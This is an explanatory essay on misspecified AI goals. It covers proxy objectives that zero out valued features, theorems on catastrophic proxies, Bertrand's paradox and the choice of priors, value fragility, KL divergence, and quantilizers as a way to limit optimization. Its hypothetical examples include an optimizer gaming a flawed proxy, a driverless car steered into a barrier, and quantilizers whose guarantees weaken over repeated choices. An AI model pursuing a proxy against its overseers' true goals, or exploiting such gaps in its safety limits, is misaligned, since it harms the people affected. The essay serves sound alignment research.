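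In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y share a limited resource, and true utility is x + y. Suppose the proxy is x + 0.05y. The optimizer still sets beauty to 0, because raising beauty slightly above 0 lowers happiness by about 0.053 per unit of beauty, while each unit of beauty adds only 0.05 to the proxy. So including a variable in the objective doesn't keep it from being set to 0 if its weight is too low.

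The frontier also limits the damage. Its worst points have a true utility of 4.25, so no proxy that increases with both features can lead to anything worse. A completely catastrophic outcome requires a feasible state that can't be compared with any other, because every alternative has more of one attribute and less of another. Cross and colleagues consider such feasible sets possible but not very natural. One example is a budget of 5 units that must all be spent on a or b. If people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, the agent spends everything on b, which is the worst choice for people, even though they and the agent both want more of each.

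This third result depends on which variables we list. If we replace beauty with the total T, true utility is just T. It no longer increases with happiness when T is fixed, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though maximizing the proxy produces the same state.

### How likely is a bad goal?

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say the theorems do not show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the function with the thin spike as "not particularly natural", and they expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strong test will be well aligned.

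The gap can be large. At the railway junction, suppose the agent misjudges one state, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The agent prefers a crash only if the error falls on the crash state (a 1/4 chance) and the score is above 0.9 (a 1/10 chance), which happens 2.5% of the time. It still chooses the best state 75% of the time.

But "a random score" doesn't specify which quantity has equally likely values. *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) uses the example of a random number X between 0 and 100. If all values of X are equally likely, the chance that X is above 50 is 1/2. If all values of X² between 0 and 10,000 are equally likely, the chance that X² is above 2,500 is 3/4. These are the same event, since X is above 50 exactly when X² is above 2,500.

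The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous version of this problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if we throw a long stick across the circle, 1/3 if we drop two pebbles on the rim and join them, and 1/4 if we drop one pebble inside and use it as the chord's midpoint. In each case, "random" means uniform in the natural variables for that procedure.

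Many people have tried to find one correct answer to Bertrand's paradox. The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to distinguish them. Shackel (2024), in *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, argues that the paradox appears to refute this rule and so threatens probabilities on continuous spaces generally.

Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends an earlier proposal to average over all possible ways of throwing the stick. Shackel had objected that such an average needs a probability distribution over ways of throwing, and that choosing one raises the same problem again. Sassoli de Bianchi replies that we don't have to choose, because every distribution that treats pieces of equal length alike gives the same average, which is 1/2 for the stick.

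He concedes, however, that the lengths have to come from somewhere, and he proves it. Suppose a position runs from 0 to 2, and we want a distribution that stays the same however we cut, rearrange, stretch and compress the range:

1. Swapping pieces of equal length must change nothing, so the distribution is uniform. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore has probability 1/2, and the interval from 0 to 1/2 has probability 1/4.
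2. Now compress the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1/2, and stretch the rest to fill the gap.
3. The interval from 0 to 1/2 now has probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the distribution has changed.

Changing variables doesn't change the answer if we convert the probabilities too. The answer changes only when we assume the new variable is uniform. For the chord, the physical procedure determines which variable to treat as uniform.

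The choice of variable can matter a great deal for AI goals. Suppose a proxy gives happiness a weight of 1 − s and beauty a weight of s. One of the two features falls to zero whenever s is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. If every s from 0 to 1 is equally likely, this happens 10% of the time. We could instead describe the proxy by the ratio of the two weights. If the ratio is anywhere from 1/1,000 to 1,000 and every tenfold range is equally likely, one of the features falls to zero 57% of the time.

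Another way to assign probabilities is to treat simple goals as more likely. A simplicity prior gives each function a probability that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Some evidence suggests that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. But Cross and colleagues point out that we can make the probability of any given function as large or small as we like by choosing a suitable universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. For instance, we could design a machine that produces the driverless car's spiked function if the first bit it reads is 0, and runs the rest of the program normally if the first bit is 1. On this machine, the spiked function is one of the two simplest possible. This is the same problem as Goodman's "grue", but with programming languages instead of human ones.

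Training is a physical procedure, like throwing the stick, so a given method presumably produces catastrophic goals at some definite rate. Researchers have to learn that rate by studying training, because they can't derive it from a uniform distribution or from simplicity alone.

### Value fragility

Some people think we can already tell that most imperfect goals are bad. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, a civilization might repeat one ideal experience forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *An even deeper atheism* and cites Katja Grace's reply that such examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different" values.

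The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found goes roughly like this. Two similar goals favour similar things in familiar situations, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two goals are no longer correlated. Knowing that a state ranks highest by the wrong goal then gives us no information about its true utility. We should therefore expect it to have the average true utility of a random state, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to us.

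Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because its defenders still have to explain when and why the two goals diverge. The argument also relies on an average over "random" states, which depends on how we count them. At the railway junction, average human value is 0.5 if we count four states but 0.02 if we distinguish 97 kinds of wreckage.

He then tests the argument on people, because their values also differ and the argument doesn't require the two goals to differ by any minimum amount. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want to prevent suffering. They agree about many ordinary cases, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that you can't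 trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself after a book has slightly changed your values.

One could reply that people would come to agree if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Still, he expects many people to create a far better future than an AI that wants only paperclips. If he is right, a difference in values doesn't by itself make the outcome terrible, and we need to know which differences are dangerous.

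In Neth's example, the size of the difference between the proxy and true utility matters a great deal. True utility falls by less than 0.1% if the proxy gives beauty 90% of its proper weight, but by 36% if it gives beauty only 5%. Yet the barrier at the fork shows that a proxy can be almost exactly right nearly everywhere and still lead to the worst state. Whether a different goal leads to a bad outcome therefore depends on where the difference is as well as how big it is.

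### What a reference distribution provides

If we can't say how likely a bad goal is, we can try to limit how far an optimizer goes in pursuing it. We can do this without choosing variables by comparing the optimizer's behaviour with a reference distribution, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their base policy.

Ordinary distance won't work because it depends on the choice of parameter. A runner's speeds of 6, 10 and 15 kilometres per hour correspond to paces of 10, 6 and 4 minutes per kilometre. The middle run is closer to the slow one in speed but closer to the fast one in pace.

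The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q. If their densities are p and q, it is

D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

A smooth invertible change of variables doesn't alter the ratio of two densities at the same point, so it doesn't alter the KL divergence. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves the same for all f-divergences, a family of measures built from this ratio that includes KL divergence.

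Suppose a gardener lays out square flower beds with sides x of up to 1 metre. By habit, she makes every length equally likely, so q(x) = 1. A new policy favours large beds, with p(x) = 2x. If we describe the beds by their area, y = x², the new policy has density 1 and the habit has density 1/(2√y), so the new policy now looks uniform and the habit looks biased towards small beds. The KL divergence of the new policy from the habit is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193, in both cases. But the squared Euclidean distance between the densities, which is the integral of their squared difference, is 1/3 for side length and infinite for area.

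In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) start from invariance and derive these measures. They require a method of inference to give the same answer when we restate a problem in an equivalent form, and prove that the method must then minimize an f-divergence from some reference. Two further requirements leave only KL divergence.

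That still doesn't determine which reference to use. Trésor and colleagues use the example of a building whose three floors have 4, 3 and 2 rooms. If renaming the parts must make no difference, the reference has to be uniform. But a uniform reference gives the first floor a probability of 4/9 if the parts are rooms and 1/3 if they are floors.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization directly by using a reference distribution γ over actions, such as how often people would take each one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing agents, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. The quantilizer ranks actions by their expected proxy score and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

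A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. So if actions can do hidden harm, measured by a number that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of γ. With q = 0.1, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under γ has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer. Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the best possible score among strategies with this guarantee. The quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is exactly ln(1/q), or about 2.3 when q is 0.1.

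At the fork in the road, a maximizer using the spiked proxy drives into the barrier every time. A 0.1-quantilizer using the same proxy, with a γ that makes every position equally likely, ends up at the barrier only about 0.4% of the time. The proxy is just as wrong, but the spike is so narrow that nearly all of the top 10% of positions are on the two open branches.

The guarantee still holds after any change of variables if we convert γ too, but how useful it is depends on γ. If the designers had instead made γ uniform in a variable that spreads out the positions near the barrier, the car could crash far more often.

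So someone has to choose γ, and that choice determines which behaviour counts as normal. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer will probably avoid this if it is very rare under γ, but has no other protection against it.

Human behaviour is an attractive source for γ because designers can observe it without first writing down what people value. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a related reason. People who specify a reward may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the failures missing from the reward are also rare in γ, and the quantilizer rarely makes them.

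This is plausible for driving, where there are millions of hours of human examples. It is less plausible for harms that people often cause without noticing, or that mostly affect someone else. The designers also have to decide whose behaviour to use, since what counts as a normal turn would be different if the examples came from street racers rather than careful drivers.

Even a good γ may not be enough over a long period. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten separate choices, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ, so a very rare disaster may become likely enough to matter. The agent could apply the limit to whole plans instead, but then γ has to be based on how likely people are to follow each plan from beginning to end, and there is no human record of plans that no person could carry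 out.
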